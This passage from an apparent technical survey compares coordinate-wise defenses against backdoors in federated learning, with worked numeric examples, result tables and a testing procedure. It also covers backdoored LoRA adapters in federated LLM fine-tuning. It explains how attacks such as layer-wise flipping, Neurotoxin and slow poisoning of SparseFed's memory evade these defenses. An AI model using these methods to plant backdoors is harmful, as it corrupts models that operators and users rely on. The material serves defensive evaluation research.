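A layer can hold more than a million coordinates, so a check on single layers still compresses many numbers into one. Some defenses act on each coordinate separately instead. In the example used below, ten clients submit these values for a coordinate that honest training rarely changes:

−0.04, −0.03, −0.02, −0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.30

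The last value comes from an attacker who wants to raise the coordinate. The nine honest values sum to zero, so plain averaging raises the coordinate by 0.03.

### Limiting extreme values

The coordinate-wise median replaces the average at each coordinate with the middle value, or with the average of the two middle values if the number of values is even. In the example it gives 0.01, with or without the attacker. The trimmed mean drops the f largest and f smallest values and averages the rest, which gives 0.005 with f = 1. Under either rule, the attacker gains nothing by submitting 0.30 instead of 0.03.

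Honest clients submit similar values at coordinates they rarely update, so an attack such as Neurotoxin can change those coordinates only slightly in each round. But the attacker can make these small changes in the same direction every round, and honest clients have no reason to reverse them, because their images contain no trigger.

Ozdayi, Kantarcioglu and Gel tested the median on IID Fashion-MNIST data in *Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate* (2020). The attackers stamped a plus sign on images of sandals and labeled them sneakers. The backdoor worked every time, with or without the median. Adding clipping and strong noise reduced its success rate to 10.5%, but main-task accuracy fell from 92.8% to 85.8%. The backdoor's success also depended on the trigger. On non-IID handwritten digits, a backdoor with a copyright-logo trigger succeeded only 0.1%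 of the time against the median with clipping.

*SparseFed* (Panda, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2021) tested the trimmed mean on thousands of simulated devices, each holding images of a single class. About two of the 100 devices in each round were attackers, which sent identical updates to make the model mislabel 500 chosen images. The attack succeeded on 45% of those images with CIFAR-10, 81% with CIFAR-100 and 100% with Fashion-MNIST.

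Panda and colleagues explain that trimming leaves malicious updates in because they are close to zero at most coordinates. That accounts for the small entries but not the few large ones, which presumably cause the damage. Updates from devices with different classes also vary widely at heavily updated coordinates, which probably lets large malicious entries pass as ordinary.

### Reversing the step where clients disagree

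Robust learning rate, the defense that Ozdayi and colleagues propose, treats the signs of the clients' updates as votes. At each coordinate, the server counts +1 for a positive entry and −1 for a negative one, then sets its learning rate:

learning rate = η if |sum of signs| ≥ θ, and −η otherwise

In the example, six values are positive and four are negative, so the sum of their signs is 2. With θ = 4, the server reverses the step and moves the coordinate by −0.03. At a busy coordinate where all nine honest clients agree on the sign and the attacker sends the opposite one, the sum is 8 in absolute value, so the server takes the normal step.

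The reversal matters, because the backdoor again worked every time on IID Fashion-MNIST when Ozdayi and colleagues tested a plain majority vote instead. In that vote, the server moves each coordinate a fixed distance in the direction most clients prefer, so a six-to-four vote for the attacker's direction would move the coordinate that way.

This defense should be strongest on coordinates that honest clients rarely update. But if the signs of honest clients' updates there are as random as coin flips, a server with ten clients and θ = 4 reverses about 66% of the steps, whether or not anyone attacks. Zhuang and colleagues ran the defense on IID Fashion-MNIST without malicious clients and found that it still reversed a significant number of coordinates.

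In the original 2020 experiments, backdoor success on IID Fashion-MNIST fell from 100% to 0%, and accuracy fell only from 93.4% to 92.9%. On handwritten digits from 3,383 users, a tenth of them malicious, backdoor success fell from 99.5% to 0% and accuracy from 98.5% to 95.2%. On IID CIFAR-10, with four attackers among 40 clients, backdoor success fell from 88.6% to 9.0%. These experiments used a small network, and each backdoor affected images of only one class.

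Later tests found much weaker protection. In 2024 experiments by Zhuang and colleagues, the plain square still succeeded more than 60% of the time on both large networks. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning* (2026) used Fashion-MNIST again, with a larger network, ResNet9. Under robust learning rate, the plain trigger succeeded 31% to 65% of the time and DBA 54% to 63%.

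### The layer-wise flipping attack

Ozdayi and colleagues considered an attacker who tries to exploit the reversal by negating its loss function. The attack failed, with a success rate of 0.7% on IID data and 3% on non-IID data, because a client that negates its loss trains its model away from the backdoor and has no useful update to submit.

The layer-wise flipping attack of Zhuang and colleagues trains the backdoor normally and reverses the finished update:

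submitted model = global model − (poisoned model − global model)

The poisoned model here is clean except in its backdoor-critical layers. Zhuang and colleagues say the attack flips only those layers, but the printed formula flips the clean layers too.

In the example, the attacker submits −0.30 instead of 0.30. Five values are now positive and five negative, so the server reverses the average of −0.03 and moves the coordinate by +0.03, as the attacker wanted. If the vote had passed the threshold, the server would have moved the coordinate away from the backdoor.

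The table gives average backdoor success under robust learning rate, in percent, with θ = 4 and one attacker among ten clients.

| Network | Data | Plain square | Layer-wise poisoning | Layer-wise flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | Non-IID | 15.1 | 0.0 | 66.1 |
| Small network | IID | 5.4 | 0.0 | 40.9 |
| VGG19 | Non-IID | 74.0 | 89.2 | 0.6 |
| VGG19 | IID | 77.5 | 89.4 | 0.7 |
| ResNet-18 | Non-IID | 60.8 | 82.1 | 0.7 |
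| ResNet-18 | IID | 66.3 | 72.3 | 1.0 |

Flipping works only on the small network, where the server reverses the critical layer. On the larger networks, the attack already succeeds without flipping, so the votes at the coordinates that matter must usually pass the threshold. The reason honest clients would agree more there is unclear.

Either way, one of the two versions succeeded in each setting. An attacker who suspects this defense could try both against its own clean models before choosing one.

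### Applying only the largest entries

SparseFed lets the server change only a few coordinates per round. It works as follows:

1. The server clips every client's update to a fixed norm and averages the results.
2. It adds the average to a memory that holds everything it has not yet applied.
3. It applies the k entries of the memory with the largest absolute values to the global model.
4. It sets those k entries of the memory to zero and keeps the rest for the next round.

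The published algorithm also uses momentum, which the example below ignores.

Clipping is essential because without it, the attackers can enlarge their updates until they fill all k places. In one test, attackers who did this flipped the labels of every image they had chosen.

A small poisoned entry is unlikely to reach the top k in its first round, but step 4 keeps it in the memory, where such entries add up over rounds if they always have the same sign. Suppose the smallest entry the server applies is always 0.20. If the attacker adds 0.03 per round to the coordinate in the example, the memory there reaches 0.21 in the seventh round and the server applies all of it. Honest clients can't correct the change while it is in the memory, because the global model they train on does not contain it yet.

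How often this happens depends on k. One of the networks has about 6.57 million parameters and trained for 2,400 rounds. With k = 1,000, the server makes at most 2.4 million single-coordinate changes, so at least 63% of the parameters never change. Poison in those parameters stays in the memory permanently. With k = 50,000, the server makes enough changes to update each parameter 18 times on average, and slow poison is much more likely to succeed.

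Panda and colleagues prove a bound on the size of the memory, but it doesn't rule this out. The bound is

total absolute value of the memory ≤ L√d × ω / (1 − ω)

for clipping norm L, d parameters and a share ω of the total that each top-k selection leaves behind. At ω = 0.5, the memory can hold as much as the largest update that passes clipping, and at ω = 0.9 nine times as much.

They also bound how far an attacker can move the final model:

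distance ≤ Λ × (1 + 2kc)^Λ × (ρ + 2γ)

Here Λ is the sum of the learning rates over all rounds, c measures how sensitive gradients are to changes in the model, ρ limits the attacker's contribution per round, and γ covers the error from sparsification. Without sparsification, the number of parameters d replaces 2k and γ disappears. The improvement is real but of little practical use, because the middle factor alone is about 10⁶⁴⁸ with k = 1,000, the paper's CIFAR learning rates, and c = 1/4, which is the paper's value for a one-layer network.

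The experiments are more informative. In the test with single-class devices described above, the attack succeeded on 100% of the chosen images with clipping alone. SparseFed reduced this to 4.6% on CIFAR-10, 23% on CIFAR-100 and 2.2% on Fashion-MNIST. A backdoor that made the model classify handwritten 7s as 1s succeeded 2.9% of the time, with 1,000 attackers among 35,000 devices. However, the appendix gives 25.6% for CIFAR-10 under federated averaging and 5.6% when devices send plain gradients, so the 4.6% may not describe ordinary federated training.

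Panda and colleagues also gave the attackers perfect knowledge of the k coordinates the server was about to update, but training only on those coordinates barely helped the attack. This strategy is the reverse of Neurotoxin, which Panda co-authored the following year. Against SparseFed, a Neurotoxin attacker would depend entirely on the memory.

In another test, attackers planted a backdoor that made a language model complete sentences about people in Athens with an insult. The backdoor entered the model slightly faster with SparseFed than with clipping alone, but honest training also removed it faster.

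A practical advantage of SparseFed over the other defenses in this group is that it could run with secure aggregation, because the server needs only the average of the clipped updates. Clients would have to prove that they had respected the norm limit. Panda and colleagues sketched such a proof but did not build it.

### Checking the signs of large entries

AlignIns uses coordinates to judge whole clients. For each client, the server computes two scores:

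direction score = cosine of the client's update and the current global model

sign score = share of the client's k largest entries whose sign matches the majority of clients

By default, k is 30% of the coordinates. The server standardizes both scores around the median, as LASA does, and drops any client more than one standard deviation away in either direction. It clips the remaining updates to their median norm and averages them.

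The sign score checks the largest entries of each client's own update, which matters for Neurotoxin, as the invented example below shows. The model has ten coordinates, so k = 3. The majority sign is positive at every coordinate, and every client's update is close to zero at the last four.

| Client | Coordinates 1 to 3 (busy) | Coordinates 4 to 6 (quiet) | Sign score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.1, −0.1, 0.05 | 3/3 |
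| Attacker that skips busy coordinates | 0, 0, 0 | 0.4, −0.3, −0.2 | 1/3 |
| Attacker that trains busy coordinates on clean data | 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.4, −0.3, −0.2 | 3/3 |

If an attacker leaves out the busy coordinates, its poison moves into the top 30% of its own update, which the server inspects. Sending larger clean entries along with the same poison pushes it out of the top 30%, so the check misses it. Neurotoxin with its usual k of 1% to 5% lies between these cases, because it excludes only the busiest coordinates and can still make large, honest-looking changes elsewhere. The last row is essentially the attack that *Hammer and Anvil* proposed but did not test.

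*Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection* reports how much each part of AlignIns contributes against a plain trigger. On IID CIFAR-10, using either the sign score or the direction score alone kept backdoor success below 4%. On non-IID data, backdoor success was 94% with the sign score alone, 78% with the direction score alone and 47% with both. Adding the final clipping step to both scores reduced it to 1.7%.

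Much of the protection on non-IID data therefore depends on limiting the length of updates, which several attacks already do. The evidence for checking the top 30% of entries is also weaker than the paper suggests. Without clipping, backdoor success was 47% when the server checked the top 30%, 78% at 50% and 62% at 70%, so it did not change steadily with the share of entries checked.

### Subspaces and importance weights

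Lockdown confines each client's training to a subset of the coordinates. Its effect on an attack depends on who picks the subset. If the server assigned each client a random quarter of the coordinates, an attacker would be able to train any given coordinate only a quarter of the time.

If clients choose which coordinates to train, an attacker can pick the ones its backdoor needs, which honest clients barely change. The server could discard updates to coordinates that very few clients chose. For example, if nine honest clients all train coordinates 1 to 3 and the attacker trains 4 to 6, requiring at least three clients per coordinate removes the whole backdoor. The attacker would then have to share coordinates with honest clients, whose training could overwrite its changes.

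Other methods weight coordinates by their Fisher information, which measures how strongly a parameter affects the model's predictions. For a single parameter, it is the average squared gradient of the log-probability of the label. Gradients of 0.5, −0.4, 0.6 and −0.5 on four examples give a Fisher information of 0.255, while gradients of 0.1, 0, −0.1 and 0 give 0.005.

A server could use these weights in two opposite ways. Protecting the important coordinates from change preserves the main task but leaves the unimportant ones open to change, and PerDoor targets those. If the server instead scales each step in proportion to importance, a parameter with importance 0.005 moves a fiftieth as far as one with importance 0.255. The attacker's step of 0.03 in the first example would shrink to 0.0006.

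Ozdayi and colleagues used Fisher information only to analyze their defense, robust learning rate. They found the 100 parameters that mattered most for giving triggered images the attacker's label and the 100 that mattered most for giving them the correct label, then tracked how both groups changed. The attackers' influence soon dominated under plain averaging, but the honest clients' influence dominated under robust learning rate. The calculation requires triggered images, which a real server would not have.

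### Direct tests against Neurotoxin

The AlignIns experiments compare several of these defenses against Neurotoxin and a plain trigger. Four of the 20 clients were malicious and each poisoned half of its data. All data was IID. The table gives backdoor success in percent, and accuracy measured without an attack. It includes Multi-Krum, which checks whole updates, for comparison.

| Defense | CIFAR-10, plain | CIFAR-10, Neurotoxin | CIFAR-10, accuracy | CIFAR-100, plain | CIFAR-100, Neurotoxin | CIFAR-100, accuracy |
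|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.6 | 79.4 | 89.5 | 99.5 | 93.4 | 64.3 |
| Multi-Krum | 97.5 | 89.2 | 87.0 | 1.5 | 99.9 | 51.3 |
| Robust learning rate | 2.0 | 3.9 | 79.2 | 99.9 | 0.0 | 44.3 |
| Lockdown | 10.8 | 3.3 | 88.6 | 24.1 | 0.7 | 62.9 |
| AlignIns | 2.2 | 2.2 | 88.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 63.5 |

On CIFAR-100, Multi-Krum stopped the plain trigger but not Neurotoxin, while robust learning rate stopped Neurotoxin but not the plain trigger. This would be expected if Neurotoxin's changes add little to an update's distance from the others but fall where honest clients' votes are split. The Multi-Krum result is also the best evidence that Neurotoxin can get past a whole-update check that stops an ordinary backdoor. It is not general, however, because Multi-Krum failed against both attacks on CIFAR-10.

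Robust learning rate lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points. The paper reports that the defense left an average of only 35.9% of triggered CIFAR-10 images correctly labeled, but the six results behind that figure average about 75%. The paper gives the same 35.9% for no defense, which suggests a copying error.

Results for AlignIns on non-IID data conflict. In the same paper, AlignIns withstood Neurotoxin at every level of skew, even when 30% of clients were malicious, while robust learning rate and Lockdown no longer gave satisfactory protection at that share. But AlignIns failed on non-IID CIFAR-10 in *FedSurrogate*'s tests, which used a different network and longer malicious training.

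Lockdown's results also depended on every client taking part in every round. When 20 of 100 clients were sampled per round, the plain trigger succeeded against Lockdown more than 99.9% of the time, on both IID and non-IID data. AlignIns kept the trigger's success rate below 2%. AlignIns also did well in the 2026 tests on Fashion-MNIST, where the plain trigger and DBA succeeded 3% to 8% of the time.

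### What honest clients with rare data lose

In the ten-client example, the server would see the same numbers if the 0.30 came from an honest client that holds the only images of some rare class. The median and the trimmed mean would discard almost all of that client's contribution. Robust learning rate would move the coordinate in the wrong direction, which could make the model worse on the client's images than if the client had not taken part. SparseFed would add 0.03 to its memory, where it might remain forever if the client took part only once.

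When Panda and colleagues trained on single-class devices without any attackers, CIFAR-10 accuracy was 90% with no defense but 10% with the median, which is no better than guessing. A coordinate that matters for one class matters for only about a tenth of the devices, so the median there is close to zero. The trimmed mean reached 81%. SparseFed reached 80% with k = 1,000 and 87% with k = 50,000, so the smaller k, which leaves less room for slow poisoning, also lost more accuracy. Xu and colleagues attribute such losses to using the same mask for all clients, which is why LASA selects the largest entries of each update separately.

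AlignIns can drop many honest clients even when nobody attacks. If its two scores were independent and normally distributed, a limit of one standard deviation on each would keep only about 47% of honest updates. With IID data this does little harm, because the remaining clients hold similar images. With non-IID data, it is more likely to drop clients with rare data.

Average accuracy can hide this kind of loss. If a class makes up 1% of the test images and its accuracy falls from 80% to zero, overall accuracy drops by only 0.8 points.

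Ozdayi and colleagues suggest turning on robust learning rate only when the model has almost finished training, mainly because the defense slows training. On the handwritten digits, they turned it on once accuracy had passed 97%. A threshold of 7, which had worked when the defense ran from the start, cut backdoor accuracy to 2% at first, but backdoor accuracy was back up to 45% by round 500. A threshold of 8 held it to 1.4%, and the model's final accuracy was 93.4%.

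## Testing a defense against these attacks

Published results for the same defense often conflict, as they do for AlignIns on non-IID data, so anyone choosing a defense should test it on their own model and data. A sensible order is:

1. Fix the threat model.
2. Run the defense with no attacker, and record main-task accuracy and the share of honest updates it rejects.
3. Run an ordinary backdoor, such as the plain square.
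4. Run attacks confined to a few layers, attacks confined to some coordinates, and attacks that keep every layer within the honest range.
5. Let the attacker adapt to the defense.
6. Vary the skew of the data, the share of malicious clients and how often they take part.
7. Repeat everything over several random seeds.

Each attack also needs a run without the defense. Otherwise a weak attack looks the same as a strong defense.

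### Fixing the threat model

Dao and colleagues found that most basic settings vary from paper to paper. Attackers may take part in a single round, at fixed intervals, or in every round of an attack window. The Dirichlet parameter for non-IID data ranges from 0.2 to 0.9.

Papers also differ on whether malicious clients share a dataset. Dao and colleagues found that Neurotoxin depends on shared data for its effect. When the datasets differ, each attacker avoids different coordinates, so together they change more of the coordinates that honest clients use, and honest training erases the backdoor sooner. Dao and colleagues give attackers different data in their main tests. But someone who controls several clients can copy data between them, so shared data is the safer assumption for a defender.

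Errors in attack code can distort results too. Most implementations add the trigger to an image after normalizing its pixel values, although a real attacker can only change the original image. The published code for A3FL, an attack that optimizes its trigger, allowed impossible pixel values. When Dao and colleagues fixed this, the attack became much weaker.

### Running the defense with no attacker

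Some defenses fail because they lower accuracy on clean inputs too much. On FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, Dao and colleagues measured clean accuracy of 74.8% with plain averaging, 54.1% with the median, 27.9% with robust learning rate and 10.2% with FoolsGold. Robust learning rate held the plain trigger's success rate to 0.2% on the same dataset, but few operators would deploy a model that is wrong on most clean inputs.

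The run also measures false alarms. In rounds without malicious clients, FLAME rejected 39.3% of honest updates and DeepSight rejected 25.6%. BackdoorIndicator, which plants a test task in the global model and checks how clients' training affects it, flagged 99.1% of them. Multi-Krum rejected none, but only because Dao and colleagues gave it the number of malicious updates in each round. No real server has that information, so their ranking of Multi-Krum as the best detector deserves much less weight.

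### Starting with an ordinary backdoor

In the main CIFAR-10 experiments of Dao and colleagues, ten of 100 clients are malicious and the server draws ten clients at random each round. The attack starts after 2,000 rounds of clean training and 300 more with the defense on. It lasts 300 rounds, and training continues for another 300 to see how long the backdoor survives.

In the experiments of Dao and colleagues, FLAME caught only 11.5% of the malicious updates carrying a fixed trigger, and the backdoor succeeded 84% of the time. Zhuang and colleagues tested FLAME against a similar trigger on the same network, and the backdoor succeeded only 7% of the time. Dao and colleagues attacked a converged model, poisoned 31% of each batch instead of half, and let the number of attackers vary from round to round. Any of these differences could explain the gap.

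If a defense fails against layer-wise poisoning, a tester who hasn't first tried an ordinary backdoor might wrongly blame the attack's choice of layers, when the ordinary backdoor would have succeeded too. Dao and colleagues report no results for layer-wise poisoning, so a tester using their benchmark has to add that attack, preferably with layer substitution analysis repeated in each round. Neurotoxin should leave out 1% to 5% of the coordinates, because larger shares often weaken it. Gradient alignment covers the case where no layer's update is unusually large.

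### Letting the attacker adapt

The attacker should know the defense's code and default settings, as anyone can for a published method. It can then simulate the filter with its own clean models, as layer-wise poisoning does, or look for a step in the defense that it can influence.

Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FedBAP*, propose a defense that shows why this step matters. Their method trains the model to ignore triggers and never inspects updates:

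1. At round 100, each client searches for the smallest image patch that makes the model give one particular class. The server averages the patches' outlines and keeps the pixels whose average is at least 0.5.
2. Each client fills this outline with the pattern that most disturbs the model's internal features.
3. In every later round, clients stamp the pattern on their own images and train the model to give the correct labels.
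4. The server increases the weight of this extra training when its effect fades.

The table gives average backdoor success on non-IID CIFAR-10, in percent.

| Defense | ResNet-18, plain square | ResNet-18, layer-wise poisoning | VGG19, plain square | VGG19, layer-wise poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.9 | 91.3 | 60.2 | 85.1 |
| Multi-Krum | 56.1 | 20.5 | 22.2 | 61.8 |
| FLTrust | 88.6 | 29.3 | 8.7 | 6.0 |
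| Robust learning rate | 70.3 | 3.6 | 38.3 | 6.8 |
| FLAME | 93.4 | 95.6 | 79.2 | 71.5 |
| Flip | 4.4 | 8.6 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| FedBAP | 1.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.8 |

Like Flip, FedBAP targets the trigger itself. Its larger advantage over Flip was against A3FL, which succeeded every time under Flip but less than 3% of the time under FedBAP.

Yan and colleagues did not test an attacker who adapts to FedBAP. The published algorithm computes the outline only once, so an attacker could wait until after round 100 to attack, or move its trigger then. Malicious clients also help compute the outline, and they report the losses the server uses to set the strength of the extra training.

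By contrast, Yan and colleagues did tune the defense to the attacks. When they raised the share of malicious clients to as much as 40%, they also raised FedBAP's strength setting from 1 to 1.5 for layer-wise poisoning and to 3 for A3FL. With 40% of clients malicious, A3FL's backdoor came back at settings below 3, and accuracy fell at 4. The operator of a real server doesn't know which attack it faces, so a fair test fixes the defense's settings before running the attacks.

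FedBAP also raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 85.8% to 90.0% under the plain square trigger. Yan and colleagues attribute the gain to more robust features, but their clients make ten training passes per round on top of the usual two. Plain averaging with twelve passes would be a better comparison.

### Varying the conditions and repeating the runs

How often the attackers take part can reverse the ranking of defenses. The table shows results from Dao and colleagues for a fixed trigger on CIFAR-10. In the repeated attack, malicious clients take part whenever the server draws them. In the single attack, all of them take part in one round and enlarge their updates. Success rates are in percent.

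| Defense | Repeated attack, average of last 30 rounds | Repeated attack, highest | Rounds above 50% after the attack | Single attack, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2 | 70.5 | 263 | 99.4 |
| Median | 59.5 | 90.9 | 6 | 49.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6 | 94.6 | 20 | 0.8 |
| Krum | 5.1 | 20.2 | 0 | 75.8 |
| Robust learning rate | 11.3 | 100 | 97 | 0.0 |
| Norm clipping | 48.9 | 59.4 | 127 | 0.0 |

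The trimmed mean stopped the single attack and failed against the repeated one, while Krum did the opposite. Dao and colleagues explain that the enlarged updates lie far from the honest ones but close to each other, and Krum selects updates that are close to others.

Some differences between rows may come from the server's learning rate. Dao and colleagues set it to 0.1 for defenses that use one, and found that a low rate slows both the attack and the recovery. If the median and the trimmed mean ran without a server learning rate, that would help explain why backdoors under those two defenses grew stronger than the undefended one but faded within 20 rounds.

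When the server draws clients at random, changing the share of malicious clients changes both how often they attack and how often several attack in the same round. If ten of 100 clients are malicious and the server draws ten, about 33% of rounds contain no attacker and 26% contain two or more. Yang and colleagues found that the plain square did better against Multi-Krum under random draws than with exactly one attacker per round, because random draws sometimes selected several attackers at once. To separate these effects, a tester can fix the number of attackers per round and vary only the interval between attacks.

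The number of seeds needed depends on the defense. In the 2024 experiments, layer-wise poisoning on VGG19 had a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points under Multi-Krum and 31.6 under FLTrust. The uncertainty of an average is roughly the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of seeds. Five seeds give an uncertainty of about 1 point for Multi-Krum and 14 for FLTrust. Reducing the FLTrust uncertainty to 5 points would take about 40 seeds.

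### Reading acceptance and success together

Testing a defense that filters updates has four possible outcomes, depending on the malicious acceptance rate and the backdoor success rate. Each outcome has a likely explanation and a check that can confirm it.

| Malicious updates accepted | Backdoor success | Likely meaning | Example | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most | High | The defense failed | Layer-wise poisoning on ResNet-18 under FLAME: 93% accepted, 90% success | Whether the plain square also succeeds |
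| Most | Low | The attack is weak | Poisoned non-critical layers on VGG19 under FLAME: 98.5% accepted, 3.4% success | The same attack with no defense |
| Few | High | Rare admissions suffice | IBA's optimized trigger under Multi-Krum: 18% accepted, 100% success | The trigger on a model that nobody poisoned |
| Few | Low | The defense worked | Plain square on ResNet-18 under Multi-Krum: 3% accepted, 4% success | Honest updates rejected and main-task accuracy |

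The second outcome has an exception, because some defenses weaken the updates they accept. FLAME accepted 78% of the updates from the whole-model penalty attack at β = 0.01, but the backdoor's success rate was 28%, compared with 83% with no defense. FLAME's clipping, noise or occasional rejections must have reduced the backdoor's effect.

High attack success also needs a check when the defense admits few malicious updates, as in the IBA example. BackdoorIndicator caught 99.3% of IBA's malicious updates, but the trigger still worked every time. Dao and colleagues report that optimized triggers fooled the model on up to 60% of test images before any poisoning began. Much of IBA's success therefore comes from a weakness in the clean model, which filtering updates cannot remove.

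### Average, best and final success

Suppose that a server admits a malicious update in the first and fifth of ten rounds, and that honest training wears the backdoor down in between. Its success rate in each round might be

90, 70, 45, 25, 92, 72, 46, 24, 14, 8

The best value is 92%, the average is 49% and the final value is 8%. All three are correct, but the final value depends on when the experiment happened to stop. The best value matters if the operator might release the model after any round. A plot of every round, or the share of rounds above some limit, is more informative than any one of these numbers.

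The period a test covers also matters, because a defense can appear to succeed if the test stops when the attack does. Against the robust learning rate defense, a backdoor that used unusual images instead of a stamped trigger averaged 2.8% over the last 30 rounds of the attack, but Dao and colleagues report a peak of 100% and a lifespan of 133 rounds after the attack.

Comparing the measures can also expose mistakes. Yan and colleagues report an average success of 64.4% and a best of 48.0% for the plain square under FLTrust on CIFAR-100, but an average can't be higher than the best value. The 48.0% matches the main-task accuracy below it, and three other "best" values in the same table also repeat the accuracy figure.

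### One attack, four different results

Four papers tested layer-wise poisoning against Multi-Krum with VGG19 on non-IID CIFAR-10. All used 100 clients, ten of them malicious, with ten clients per round.

| Paper | Attackers per round | Rounds | What the main figure covers | Backdoor success (%) | Best success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuang and colleagues | Exactly one | 200 | Average over five runs | 75.9 | 95.9 |
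| Yang and colleagues | Exactly one | 300 | Last ten rounds, five runs | 76.4 | 93.5 |
| Yan and colleagues | Random | 200 | Last 20 rounds | 61.8 | 96.0 |
| Foroughi and colleagues | Random | Not stated | Best run | 56.8 | Not given |

The first two results agree closely, although Multi-Krum accepted 91% of the malicious updates in one paper and 63% in the other. The papers share two authors, Yang Hua and Hao Wang, so their agreement isn't fully independent confirmation.

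Random draws plausibly explain the lower figures, since a third of rounds then contain no attacker and the backdoor has time to fade. The best values are almost the same wherever the papers report them, which suggests that the backdoor reaches the same peak but does not stay there.

However, random draws can't be the whole explanation. Under FLAME, Foroughi and colleagues got a 92.5% success rate on VGG19, while Zhuang and colleagues got 60.7%. Reporting the best run should also raise a figure rather than lower it. Foroughi and colleagues used a lower threshold for critical layers, which may have weakened the backdoor.

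The disagreement is larger on ResNet-18. Under Multi-Krum, three of the papers report between 84% and 92% for the attack, while Yan and colleagues report 20.5%, below the 56.1% they found for the plain square. But on IID data, their ResNet-18 results closely match the 2024 paper's, with 97.1% for layer-wise poisoning and 3.5% for the plain square, which suggests that the disagreement comes from the non-IID split. Yan and colleagues set the split with a parameter of 0.9 and say that 1.0 means IID, but in the method they cite, a higher value means more skew, so readers can't tell how skewed the data was.

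Yan and colleagues took their attack code from Zhuang and colleagues but trained at a learning rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1, which may spread the backdoor over more layers. In their test with plain averaging, main-task accuracy was 5 to 16 points lower under layer-wise poisoning than under the plain square. Zhuang and colleagues found no such loss in their 2024 paper, so the two groups probably didn't run equivalent attacks.

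Given gaps of this size, a 20-point difference between two defenses tested in different papers is very weak evidence of which one is better.

### Secure aggregation

All the filters in this comparison need individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. In a common form of the protocol, each pair of clients agrees on a random number. One client adds it to its update and the other subtracts it, so the random numbers cancel in the total.

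Suppose that clients A, B and C have the values 0.03, −0.01 and 0.30 at some coordinate. A and B share the number 5.1, A and C share 2.4, and B and C share 7.7.

| Client | True value | Value sent |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.03 | 0.03 + 5.1 + 2.4 = 7.53 |
| B | −0.01 | −0.01 − 5.1 + 7.7 = 2.59 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.30 − 2.4 − 7.7 = −9.80 |
| Total | 0.32 | 0.32 |

The server learns the correct total but can't see that C's value is ten times A's. Real protocols choose the random numbers so that a single masked value reveals nothing, and they can recover when a client drops out.

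To protect against backdoors, an operator therefore has to give up some privacy, have clients prove in encrypted form that their updates pass the check, or choose a defense that needs only totals, such as SparseFed. FedBAP might also qualify, since its server only averages outlines, losses and updates, but Yan and colleagues do not test it with secure aggregation.

### What finer checks cost

Checking distances layer by layer takes little more arithmetic than checking them over the whole update, because the squared distance over the whole update is the sum of the squared distances over its layers. Simple aggregation rules take little time on small models. For a small network on FEMNIST, with 30 clients per round, Dao and colleagues measured 0.35 seconds for plain averaging, 0.33 for the median and 0.44 for Krum.

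Checks that run the clients' models take more computation, and so do defenses that add training. When FedBAP starts, each client makes 100 passes over its data per class to search for a patch. That adds up to 1,000 passes for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for CIFAR-100, while an ordinary round takes two. Phones may not finish in time, especially if the server drops slow clients.

### Language models with adapters

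Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers with fewer than about 20 million parameters. The survey *Federated Large Language Models* (2025) criticizes backdoor studies in its field for strong assumptions and narrow experiments. Two papers from 2026 give some idea of how well existing defenses work when clients train adapters for much larger models.

In *FedGraph*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models of about 7 billion parameters each with LoRA, a common type of adapter. Ten clients took part in all 20 rounds, and up to four were malicious. In one test on LLaMA-2, where the trigger made the model produce negative text, the VPI attack succeeded 81% of the time with plain averaging, 88% with FLAME, and 0% with FedGraph, their own defense.

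FedGraph links clients whose updates have a cosine similarity above 0.8, describes each client by its position in the resulting graph, and discards outliers. Chen and colleagues found that malicious clients' updates were more similar to each other than honest clients' were, a signal that a lone attacker would not produce.

The FedGraph abstract claims that the defense consistently keeps attack success below 10%, but the paper's results include 21% for a jailbreak attack and 18% for a refusal attack on LLaMA-2. The jailbreak tests are also a poor measure of backdoors. With plain averaging, one attack on LLaMA-2 succeeded 48% of the time with the trigger and 44% without it, so the poisoned training had mostly made the model less safe in general.

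*Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée et al., 2026) studied 16 participants who exchanged adapters with their neighbors, without a server. A single attacker trained its adapter to refuse any request that contained a trigger word. Without a defense, the backdoor's success rate reached 48% to 63% on average among the attacker's neighbors. In one setting, this rate stayed near the normal refusal rate for twelve rounds before climbing sharply, so a short test could have missed the backdoor.

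The paper includes a rare test of a coordinate-based check on adapters. AlignIns, modified to compare only neighbors, rejected more than a third of honest adapters and missed up to a quarter of malicious ones. Each participant sees only a few adapters, so AlignIns has less to compare than it would on a server.

Biswas and colleagues test the adapters' behavior instead. Their defense, CHORUS, gives each received adapter an example of a refusal linked to an arbitrary word and counts how often the adapter copies it. A second test looks for memorized refusal sentences. The neighbors then pool their results. Together, the two tests caught every malicious adapter and rejected at most 4.7% of benign ones. The method works regardless of where in the adapter the backdoor lies, but it is built for refusals and would need new tests for other targets.

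Poisoned data can also reach honest clients. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) cites a study in which poisoned examples spread across honest clients made up less than 10% of the training data. The backdoor succeeded more than 85% of the time, and defenses designed to find malicious clients failed to detect it.

Chen and colleagues tested only attacks that poison training data, and none of these is confined to chosen layers. They warn that inspecting layers separately could cause false alarms and damage a language model, but offer no experiment to support this. Zhuang and colleagues left the search for critical layers in adapters to future work.

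Chen and colleagues report that the LLaMA-2 adapter has 16,777,216 parameters, which is consistent with 128 matrices of equal size, four in each of the model's 32 blocks. If so, no matrix would dominate by size the way one layer does in the small Fashion-MNIST network. But a layer-by-layer filter would have twice as many layers to test as in ResNet-18, and so more chances of a false alarm.

The matrices also come in pairs, and only the product of each pair affects the model. Doubling one matrix and halving the other leaves the product the same, so two adapters can behave identically and still give different results when a check is run on single matrices. A tester should therefore run the check on both the separate matrices and their products.
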